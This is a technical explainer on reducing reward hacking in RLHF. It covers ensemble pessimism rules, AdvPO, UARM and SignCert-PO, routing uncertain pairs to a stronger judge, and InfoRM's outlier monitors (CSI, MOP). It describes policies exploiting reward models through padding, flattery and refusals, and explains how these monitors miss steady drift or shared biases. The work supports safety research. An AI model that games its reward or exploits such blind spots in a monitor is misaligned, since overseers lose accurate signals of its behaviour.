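Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward:

mean: the average of the members' scores

worst case: the lowest member's score

uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance of the scores

The developer chooses λ. One member that badly overrates a response still raises the mean reward, so the mean is not pessimistic. The worst-case rule avoids this if at least one member does not overrate the response.

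The table applies the rules, with λ = 0.5, to the earlier example in which five reward models scored an ordinary, a strange and a padded answer.

| Answer | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| Strange | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Padded | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.09 |

Both pessimistic rules move the strange answer from above the ordinary one to below it, but neither corrects the padded answer's score, which all five members set too high.

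This table shows each member's scores after subtracting that member's constant. In the raw scores, the third member's score is the lowest for all three answers only because its constant is the lowest. Training with the worst-case rule would then be the same as training with that reward model alone.

### The formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat the reward for a response as a random quantity r with distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary then replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays for moving away from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

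effective reward = minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + β × KL(Q from p) ]

The steps that solved the KL-penalised objective for the policy also solve this one. The adversary's best choice is

Q\*(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E[e^(−r/β)]

and E is the average under p. The bracket then equals −β log Z, so

effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

When β is very large, any departure from p costs the adversary too much, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, departures become free. The adversary then puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

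μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation that ignores skewness and everything beyond it.

Pessimism comes from adding the adversary, not from probability theory alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a reward from a Bayesian argument that treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward gives a reward of +β log E[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean, so uncertainty raises the reward. Adding the adversary makes sense if training will push the policy toward the reward model's mistakes.

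### Eight members against two

Suppose that ten reward models score a suspicious response. Eight give it 2 and two give it −2, so the mean is 1.2. The sample variance is 2.84. At β = 1, the exact formula gives

−log( 0.8 × e^(−2) + 0.2 × e^2 ) = −log(1.586) ≈ −0.46

while the variance rule gives 1.2 − 2.84/2 ≈ −0.22. The last column of the table shows how much probability the adversary puts on the two dissenting members, who start with 20%.

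| β | Exact effective reward | Variance rule | Adversary's weight on the dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 | 93% |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.9 | almost 100% |

At β = 1 the variance rule lowers the reward too little, because it doesn't account for the disagreement coming from a few very low scores. At β = 0.2 it lowers the reward far too much, to a value well below −2, the lowest score any member assigned, and no weighted average of the ten members' scores could be that low.

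The variance rule can also lower the reward when a member raises its score. If five members all give a response 1, the reward is 1. If one of them changes its score to 5, the mean rises to 1.8 but the sample variance rises to 3.2, and at β = 1 the reward falls to 0.2. The exact formula gives 1.22, and the worst-case rule gives 1. Some discounting of the lone high score is reasonable, but the variance rule gives the response a lower reward than if all five members had scored it 1.

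The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. For normally distributed scores, its relative error with K members is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% with five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution's shape are even harder to estimate from a few members.

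Their suggested λ is harder to defend at the KL penalties that developers use. With β = 0.01, λ would be 50, and the ordinary answer in the first table would lose 2.75 points for a trivial disagreement. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in reinforcement learning, which is 500 times smaller. The exact formula would not help much, because its result is never more than β log K above the lowest score. For five members that is 0.016 points, so the formula would give nearly the same result as the worst-case rule. Hahami and colleagues note that the adversary's β can differ from the policy's, but developers would again have to tune the separate value.

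### The first experiments with pessimistic ensembles

The experiments of Coste and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, because their policy had only 1.4 billion parameters and most of their reward models had 44 million. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five proxy reward models on these labels, which differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In a second condition, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

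They first tested best-of-n with n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Without label noise, all three rules improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. With noise, the improvement was up to about 75%, and only the mean still led to overoptimisation.

The reinforcement learning experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2, which kept the gold score considerably lower. Ensembles of four or five reward models worked better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

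These results look better for pessimism than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that subtracting the spread generally did no better than averaging. The flipped labels may explain part of the difference. Random flips have no pattern for the members to learn, so each member fits them somewhat differently and their errors show up as disagreement. In the experiment, the variance among members was much higher from the start when the labels were noisy. The experiment did not include a systematic bias, such as labellers preferring flattery, which would push every member the same way.

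### AdvPO and the confidence region

An ensemble penalty uses a worst-case reward estimate for each response separately. In another early study, Zhang, Ton and colleagues argued that this is too pessimistic and proposed AdvPO (adversarial policy optimisation). AdvPO uses the last-layer uncertainty described in the previous section, but finds the single set of last-layer weights that would be worst for the policy as a whole.

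Let ŵ be the trained weights and M the training-data matrix from the last-layer formula. The confidence region contains every w for which (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) is at most b². AdvPO also uses reference responses, such as good answers written by people. If g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references, the smallest advantage over the references within this region is

ŵᵀg − b × √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

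The policy is trained to maximise this quantity, less the usual KL penalty.

A small example shows why this is milder. Suppose that M is the identity matrix, b = 1, and the policy produces two responses with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each response has an uncertainty of √2, or about 1.41, on its own. But lowering the second weight reduces the first response's reward and raises the second's, so no single change of weights is worst for both. Their average embedding is (1, 0), and the joint penalty is only 1. If the reference responses also average (1, 0), the joint penalty is zero.

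This calculation is right for the average reward, because the errors on overrated and underrated responses cancel out. For the same reason, individual responses can be unreliable even when the AdvPO penalty is small.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies on human preference data and used GPT-4 and human labellers to compare their responses. On Anthropic's dialogue data, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, lost 20% and tied the rest. On Reddit summaries, it won 75% and lost 18%.

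Much of the gain on summaries came from the references. AdvPO with references beat AdvPO without them by 74% to 17%, and its lead over PPO shrank to 55% against 39% when PPO also had references. A fairer test of the confidence region compares AdvPO with a version that used the same uncertainty estimate but penalised each response separately. AdvPO won by 67% to 30% on summaries and 36% to 24.5% on dialogue, although the other version had no references.

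### Scaling the brake or the update

Uncertainty can also be used to scale the KL penalty. Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and multiply each response's KL term by the variance of its score, so the policy is penalised less for moving towards responses with reliable scores. In their example, the policy chooses among three options, and the worst option has the noisiest reward estimate. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, ordinary optimisation produced a worse policy than the starting one 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-weighted method.

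The simulation assumes that the variances are known and the errors are independent. If the ensemble members share an error, this method could do harm, because it weakens the penalty wherever they agree. In the five-member example, the variance is 2.05 for the strange answer and 0.025 for the padded one, so the penalty would be 82 times weaker for the padded answer.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* presents UARM, a method that changes the size of the policy update. UARM builds on GRPO, which draws several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability.

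The paper gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, while a bad one that is long and full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group average is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets +1.66, which means training would make the good answer less likely.

UARM's reward model predicts quantiles of the rating and combines neighbouring ones into an interval. It uses held-out ratings to decide how many to combine, so that the intervals cover, for example, 90% of those ratings. The width of a response's interval is then converted into a noise variance, and

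signal variance = variance of the group's scores − average noise variance

weight = signal variance / (signal variance + the response's noise variance)

advantage = weight × (score − group average) / √(signal variance)

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the buzzword answer and 1 for the other three. The variance of the scores is about 44 and the average noise variance is 25.75, which leaves a signal variance of about 18. The buzzword answer's weight is 0.15, and its advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.40. But the good answer's advantage also drops, from −0.15 to −0.22. The buzzword answer's score still counts fully in the group average, so the good answer remains below average and training still discourages it. A weighted average would address this directly.

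The subtraction can also leave a whole group of responses with little effect on training. This would happen to the four responses if the buzzword answer's noise had a standard deviation of 14, because the average noise variance would then exceed the variance of the scores. UARM's conversion makes this more likely. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but for a normal distribution, 1.645 is the number of standard deviations in half the width, so the estimated noise is twice as large as it should be.

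UARM's abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments include no policy training and measure only how well the reward model predicts ratings in fixed datasets. The coverage guarantee also requires new responses to resemble the calibration data, and a policy's responses move away from that data during training.

### A newer comparison

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the older methods again alongside their own, SignCert-PO. Theirs starts from the observation that the most damaging errors are those that give an advantage the wrong sign, because training then reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one. For each response they calculate the smallest change to the last-layer weights that would flip the sign:

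radius = |advantage| / distance of the response's embedding from the group's average embedding

They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/radius. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5 and lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average embedding, so their radii are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first response keeps 60% of its advantage. The second response's advantage is multiplied by −1, so training makes that response less likely instead of more likely. The method needs neither an ensemble nor the reward model's training data.

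The table shows how often a gold model preferred the trained policy's response to a human-written one. The baseline was a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The variance penalty used three smaller reward models with about the same total size as the single reward model.

| Task and policy | Starting model | No uncertainty | Variance penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
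| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

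The variance penalty did worse than training without uncertainty estimates on every summarisation run. On the instruction tasks, where ordinary training made the policy worse than its starting model, the penalty prevented most or all of the decline but produced hardly any improvement. AdvPO was better overall, though it clearly lost in one setting and roughly tied in another.

Some of these figures come from a single training run. The three small reward models may have been less accurate than the one larger model, although larger ensemble members did not make the variance penalty work with Pythia 1B. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold win rate, which a developer would not have. Their method, SignCert-PO, did not replace the KL penalty. When they cut the penalty's coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

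### When uncertainty does not bound the error

All these methods depend on uncertainty being high where reward errors are large. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* explicitly assumes that the expected size of the error is at most some increasing function of the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents, but its tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, where task designers can build in exploits that satisfy the assumption.

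For language models, the assumption fails when the reward model is confidently wrong. Reward models trained on the same comparisons share the labellers' biases, and using models from different developers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school maths problems using the average judgement of four language models from different families. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the average judgement kept becoming more favourable. The experiment did not penalise disagreement between the four models, so a pessimistic rule might have delayed the fall in accuracy.

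The opposite failure is penalising a good answer because it looks unfamiliar. Suppose an ordinary answer scores 1 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and a better one in an unusual style scores 3 with an uncertainty of 1.5. If the penalty is twice the uncertainty, their rewards are 0.6 and 0, so training favours the ordinary answer. A hacked answer with the same score and uncertainty as the better one would also receive 0. This matters because reinforcement learning is supposed to find answers that the starting model seldom writes.

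Yu, Wu and Block (2026) show in *From Curiosity to Caution* how much a penalty can depend on an answer's familiarity. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on a language model's typical answers to school maths problems. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they used its error as the measure of uncertainty. They then applied the penalty when choosing among up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the accuracy with 512 answers.

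| Selection by | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus uncertainty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Low uncertainty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helped, but on the two harder tasks it worked best on its own, without the reward model's score. Picking the most typical-looking answer gave better results than picking the one with the highest score. Yu and colleagues explain that the penalty favours answers in the familiar, requested format, while the reward model favours long-winded ones. Typical answers are a safe choice when each problem has one correct result and a standard way to present it. The experiment is weaker evidence about tasks such as essay writing, where an excellent answer may be very different from the typical one.

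Larger predictor networks halved the prediction error but gave lower accuracy than most of the small ones, apparently because they also learned to predict the features of unusual answers.

Other pessimistic methods measure unfamiliarity in a compressed representation, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does with its penalty, IBL.

### Asking a stronger judge

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward for good and bad unfamiliar answers alike, because it adds no information about which are good. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to decide when to consult another model. The reward model compares two responses directly and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before answering, judges the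 pair. Otherwise, the reward model's prediction is used.

Only epistemic uncertainty counts towards the threshold, because a stronger judge cannot settle a question on which people are evenly divided.

Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 6,800 comparisons and compared this routing with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs judged | Accuracy, uncertain pairs judged | Accuracy, random pairs judged |
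|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Judging every pair gave 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. On RewardBench, routing by uncertainty therefore gave most of the judge's benefit with fewer than half the calls. The savings in time were a little smaller, because the judge took longer on the uncertain pairs. On ordinary chat questions, routing 42.5% of all pairs to the judge gave 98.3%, more than either the reward model (95.8%) or the judge (95.5%) alone, so the two evidently made different mistakes.

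The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues trained a policy. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 29.8% with 18.3% of pairs judged, 28.5% with a similar number of random pairs judged, and 28.1% with none judged. They did not track a gold reward during training, so the slightly better policy does not establish that routing prevented hacking.

Like the penalties, routing misses the reward model's confident mistakes, because their uncertainty stays below the threshold and they never reach the judge. Developers could reduce this risk by also sending the judge a small random sample of confident pairs. If the judge overturned many of them, especially if it did so more often as training went on, that would be evidence of a hack that the uncertainty estimate had missed. The judge would also miss the hack if it shared the reward model's bias toward long or flattering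 answers.

### Why a penalised signal makes a poor alarm

Once a signal is used to lower the reward, the policy learns to keep that signal low. Coste and colleagues recorded the variance among their reward models during PPO with noisy labels. The variance rose about 2.5-fold when they trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% when they penalised the variance. Zhang, Ton and colleagues found that their uncertainty estimate rose sharply under ordinary PPO and stayed stable under AdvPO.

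In both studies the gold reward improved as well, so the low uncertainty probably reflected less hacking. A developer without a gold reward could not tell whether it did. Suppose a policy can raise its reward equally well by writing strange answers, which the ensemble members disagree about, or padded answers, which every member overrates. A variance penalty lowers the reward for the strange answers, so the policy learns to write padded ones instead. The variance then stays flat or falls while the policy continues to exploit the reward model.

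A developer who wants to penalise uncertainty and also detect reward hacking therefore needs a second signal that is not part of the reward. The developer can, for example, train against some reward models and keep another, preferably with different pretraining, only for monitoring. The monitoring model's errors will still overlap with those of the others. It also becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose a checkpoint or a penalty setting, because these choices slowly optimise against it.

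## Information-bottleneck reward models and the outlier test built on them

The embedding inside an ordinary reward model has thousands of entries, and many of them describe things that hardly affect people's preferences, such as the topic of the prompt. An outlier test on that embedding could raise false alarms about answers that are unusual only in these unimportant ways. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a reward model that compresses each response into a much smaller representation, trained to keep only what helps predict human choices. Hacked responses tended to land far from the starting model's responses in this representation, and the team used that pattern to detect reward hacking. They extended the work in October 2025 in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*.

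### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For quantities X and Y,

I(X; Y) = average of log( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

where p(x, y) is the probability of seeing x and y together. If X and Y are independent, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. An ordinary correlation coefficient measures only straight-line relationships, while mutual information responds to any kind.

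For example, let X be which of two answers is longer and Y be which one the labeller preferred, and suppose that the longer answer wins 70% of the time. With the answers in random order, the four combinations have probabilities of 35%, 15%, 15% and 35%. If X and Y were independent, each combination would have a probability of 25%. The mutual information is 0.7 × ln(0.35/0.25) + 0.3 × ln(0.15/0.25), or about 0.08 nats. If the longer answer always won, the mutual information would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

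The information bottleneck, an idea that dates from 2000, looks for a compressed representation S of an input X that still predicts a label Y. InfoRM's version maximises

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the full text of a comparison. The first term grows as S predicts the label better. The second is the information that S carries about the text beyond what the label accounts for, and β sets how heavily that information is penalized.

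In the length example, if S records only which answer is longer, it carries 0.69 nats about the text, of which 0.08 are about the label and 0.61 are not. At β = 0.1, the gain of 0.08 exceeds the penalty of 0.06, so the bottleneck keeps length. If the longer answer won only 60% of the time, the gain would be 0.02 and the penalty 0.07, so the bottleneck would drop length.

The bottleneck removes weak predictors of the labels and keeps strong ones, whether or not they relate to quality. It may still remove length if S already records how informative an answer is, because length then adds little to the prediction. Flattery is harder to remove because the labellers preferred it and no better feature explains their choices.

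### How InfoRM compresses a response

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so InfoRM optimises a bound on them. Its encoder is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of K numbers. Adding random noise scaled by σ to μ gives the latent vector s, which a small decoder network turns into a reward. The best 2024 runs used K = 128, and the 2025 experiments used 128 or 256.

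For a comparison in which the preferred response has reward r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the training loss is

loss = log( 1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)) ) + β × ( KL₁ + KL₂ )

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. KL₁ and KL₂ measure how far each response's latent distribution is from a standard normal distribution. For one response,

KL = sum over the K entries of ½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ² )

An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a KL penalty of zero, but it is pure noise. Encoding a precise value, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, raises the penalty to 3.8 nats, which adds 0.38 to the loss at β = 0.1. For comparison, a reward model that gives two responses the same score has a preference loss of 0.69. Training should therefore leave an entry as noise unless a more precise value improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty.

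This KL term applies during reward-model training and compares latent vectors with a standard normal distribution. It is separate from the KL penalty on the policy, which has its own β. Without that penalty, a policy trained against InfoRM can still move any distance from its starting model.

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in simulations like those of Coste and colleagues, again with and without flipped labels. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score fell late in training, but with InfoRM it kept rising whether or not the labels were noisy. These simulations also left out consistent label bias, which would be a harder test for a bottleneck than random flips.

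Later accuracy tests compared InfoRM with ordinary reward models built on the same four language models. On held-out comparisons from the training datasets, their accuracy was usually within half a percentage point. On four other benchmarks, InfoRM was more accurate every time, by 0.4 to 6.2 points. Policies trained against InfoRM also wrote shorter answers, which suggests that InfoRM relied less on length.

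The theoretical argument for compression is a bound on the gap between a reward model's training error and its error on new data. The bound tightens as the latent vector carries less information about the text. But it only covers new data from the same distribution as the training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy's outputs away from that distribution.

### The Cluster Separation Index

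The team's first alarm was the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). It groups the policy's latent vectors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing to know how many there are. For each cluster, it takes the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest latent vector of a starting-model response. Then

CSI = sum over clusters of (number of responses in the cluster) × (distance)

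If 100 responses form a single cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest starting-model response, the CSI is 20. If ten of them instead form a second cluster at a distance of 5, the CSI rises to 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 5 = 68.

In a training run against an ordinary reward model, the CSI on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule that ends training when the latest change in CSI is more than ten times the average of the earlier changes. The rule suits sudden hacks, but it would never stop a run in which the policy drifted into hacking at a steady pace, because each change would be about as large as the earlier ones.

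The CSI has no natural threshold, because it doubles when the number of responses doubles and depends on the scale of the latent space. Another weakness is that it depends on the single nearest starting-model response. If the starting model refused needlessly once, and the policy later refused half the time in the same way, the cluster of refusals could sit next to that one response and add almost nothing to the CSI.

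Scattered outliers can also cancel out. DBSCAN usually gives all points outside any cluster the same label, and the published pseudocode treats every label as a cluster. Two outliers on opposite sides of the starting model's responses would then be treated as one cluster with its centre among those responses, so its measured distance from them would be close to zero.

### Mahalanobis distance and MOP

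The 2025 replacement, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), tests each response separately. The developer passes the starting model's responses to a set of prompts through InfoRM's encoder and computes the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of their latent vectors. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a policy response with latent vector s is

d² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)

Suppose the latent vector has two uncorrelated entries, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 over the starting model's responses. A response that is 3 units from the mean in the first entry has a d² of 1 and is ordinary. One that is 3 units from the mean in the second entry has a d² of 36 and is a clear outlier. Euclidean distance, which the CSI uses, would be the same for both.

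If the latent vectors follow a normal distribution in K dimensions, d² follows the chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of K squared standard normal values. Each response's p-value is then the probability that a starting-model response would have a d² at least as large. The test flags responses with a p-value below 0.01, and MOP is the share of the policy's responses that it flags.

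With 128 dimensions, d² has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16, and the cut-off for a p-value of 0.01 is about 168. With 256 dimensions, the cut-off is about 312. If the assumptions hold, the test should flag about 1% of the starting model's own responses, so a healthy run has a MOP of about 1%. In a batch of 500 responses, that is about five flags, give or take two or three. Twenty-five flags would be strong evidence that the policy had moved.

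*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares three distance measures on one Llama2-7B policy's responses to AlpacaFarm prompts. Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the rest. With Euclidean distance the two groups overlapped heavily, and with cosine distance nearly all the values were close to zero. The Euclidean result also weakens the case for the CSI, although the distance from a cluster's centre may be more informative than the distance from a single response.

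### How reliable the 1% figure is

The cut-off of 168 is exact only if the developer knows the true mean and covariance. A covariance matrix for 128 entries contains 8,256 distinct values, and errors in estimating them make new responses look farther from the mean than they are. Even if the data were normally distributed, the test would flag about 14% of fresh responses from the starting model if the matrix were estimated from 1,000 of that model's responses, and about 1.4% if it were estimated from 10,000.

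Running the test on the 1,000 responses used for the estimate would hide this problem, because the matrix fits those responses too closely. A simple precaution is to set aside some starting-model responses and use the 99th percentile of their distances as the cut-off. That gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% on similar prompts without assuming a normal distribution.

Having many dimensions also makes the test less sensitive to a change in one of them. If a hack shifted every response by three standard deviations in a single direction, the average d² would rise by only 9, and about 4% of responses would exceed the cut-off. If the reward rose linearly in that direction, the shift would raise the proxy reward about as much as best-of-500. The rise in MOP from 1% to 4% would be noticeable in a large batch, so MOP could flag a checkpoint. But the test would miss about 96% of individual hacked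 responses, and the shift would have to exceed six standard deviations for it to catch half.

### Two footnotes

MOP depends on two further steps, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes only in footnotes.

A filter enforces approximate normality before the chi-squared test by keeping only the samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid, measured by Mahalanobis distance. With normal data, this makes little difference. Removing the farthest 5% of responses in 128 dimensions would shrink the estimated variances by only about 1.5%.

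However, real responses may form several groups. Suppose that 5% of the starting model's responses are refusals that lie far from everything else. The filter would remove them from the reference sample, and the test would flag refusals as outliers even when the starting model wrote them. The starting model's MOP would be about 6%, so a policy with the same MOP might not have changed at all. Developers who use the filter should first compute MOP on unfiltered starting-model responses, then look for a rise above that level.

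The other footnote mentions applying a "locality-preserving mapping" to the latent vectors, which keeps nearby responses close together and makes hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. The distances are then computed from the mapped vectors instead of InfoRM's own. InfoRM's training pulls its latent vectors towards a normal distribution, but the mapping might not preserve that. If the mapping also changes the number of dimensions, the cut-off changes too. It would be 9.2 for two dimensions.

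The mapping affects the strength of the evidence as well as the calculation. If the researchers chose it because it made known hacks stand out, that choice explains some of the separation they report, and a new kind of hack might stand out less.

### What happened to MOP during training

The main experiments used Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers fine-tuned each on conversations from ShareGPT, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and then trained policies with PPO.

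Under ordinary reward models, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply later for all four models on three sets of prompts. For Llama2-7B, the researchers also tracked MOP on fifteen datasets, including trivia questions, questions with false premises and safety prompts. In the same runs, the policy's win rate against its starting model, as judged by GPT-4, fell late in training. The fifteen datasets supplied prompts for the same policies, so the results show that the pattern holds across topics but do not count as fifteen independent training runs.

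In the latent space, the policies' normal responses mostly stayed close to the starting model's responses, while those that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were far away. KL divergence rises with both good and bad changes, but in these runs the latent distance rose much more with bad ones, at least for the kinds GPT-4 looked for: repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. Those problems are conspicuous, and a smoothly written answer that flatters the user might well stay close to the starting model's responses.

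In the runs with an ordinary reward model, InfoRM served only as a monitor, so the policy was not trained against the outlier test. However, a policy can exploit features that the ordinary reward model uses but InfoRM's encoder discards, and such exploits may leave the latent vector unchanged. If InfoRM also supplies the reward, the policy cannot raise its score without changing the latent vector, because that vector is the decoder's only input. The policy might still raise its score considerably while its latent vectors stay within the starting model's distribution.

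The researchers also used MOP to choose training settings. In runs with Llama2-7B, MOP rose late in training when InfoRM's β was below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 and above. Win rates judged by GPT-4 were also best at 0.1. MOP alone would not have identified that value, because it was also low at higher values, where compression is stronger. MOP can show that compression is too weak but not that it is too strong, since even a policy that never changed would have a low MOP.

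Another test used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model. The stopped policy had a higher win rate than one trained to the end, and it did better than one trained with a KL penalty. This is the most direct evidence that MOP is useful, but it covers only one language model and two sets of prompts, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. A comparison with stopping at a fixed step or a fixed KL divergence would show how much MOP contributed.

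Miao and colleagues note that their alarm reacts with some delay and requires running the policy on test prompts. Both limitations also apply to MOP when a developer computes it at saved checkpoints.

### The same test in an ordinary reward model

The team concluded that the outlier test works only in InfoRM's compressed space, so developers cannot skip InfoRM and run the test on an existing reward model. In an ordinary reward model's internal representation, the team found that responses were more spread out and some of the outliers were not hacked.

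The evidence for this is a visual comparison of two t-SNE plots. These plots show high-dimensional data in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together but distorting longer distances, so they are a poor way to judge how far out a response lies. Comparing the error rates of Mahalanobis distance in both representations would be more convincing.

Some evidence makes it doubtful that distance is informative only after compression. The last-layer variance that Zhang, Ton and colleagues used, eᵀM⁻¹e, tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward in an ordinary reward model. It has almost the same form as d², but it measures distance from the origin instead of the mean and uses the reward model's training responses instead of the starting model's. This finding does not strictly conflict with the earlier result, because a signal can follow the average gap without picking out individual hacked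 responses.

Compression makes the covariance matrix easier to estimate. An embedding with 4,096 entries has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct values, and the matrix can be inverted only if it is estimated from more than 4,096 starting-model responses. With 128 entries, a few thousand responses give a usable estimate.

### IBL, the latent distance as a penalty

The 2025 work also uses Mahalanobis distance to lower the reward during training. With a penalty called IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation), the policy maximises the average of

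reward − γ × √d²

where γ sets the penalty's strength. Unlike the KL penalty, IBL allows harmless changes of wording as long as the latent vector stays near the starting model's cloud.

GPT-4 compared policies trained against InfoRM with IBL to policies trained against InfoRM with a KL penalty or no penalty. Each cell in the table gives the shares of prompts on which the IBL policy won and lost, and the rest were ties.

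| Language model | Helpfulness, against KL | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against KL | Harmlessness, against no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0% / 13.0% | 28.2% / 24.2% | 30.0% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4% / 16.8% | 25.8% / 20.8% | 32.0% / 26.0% | 43.6% / 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7% / 15.9% | 31.5% / 19.4% | 33.3% / 27.2% | 42.0% / 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% / 17.0% | 31.5% / 28.1% | 31.6% / 27.5% | 34.8% / 19.6% |

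On helpfulness prompts, IBL beat the KL penalty easily but was only slightly better than no penalty in most cases, so much of its lead over KL must come from the damage the KL penalty did. The researchers say they tuned the KL coefficient for the best results, from candidates as low as 0.0001, which is close to no penalty. A coefficient tuned for helpfulness alone should not have done so much worse than no penalty, so the chosen value was probably a compromise between the two kinds of prompt.

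On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some hacking, IBL was clearly better than no penalty and a little better than KL. Overall, the results suggest that IBL limited hacking about as well as KL where hacking occurred, and reduced quality much less elsewhere.

Without a penalty, InfoRM did worse than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty on harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, winning 29.7% of comparisons and losing 37.8%. With Llama3-8B the two were nearly even, with InfoRM winning 25.1% and losing 27.3%.

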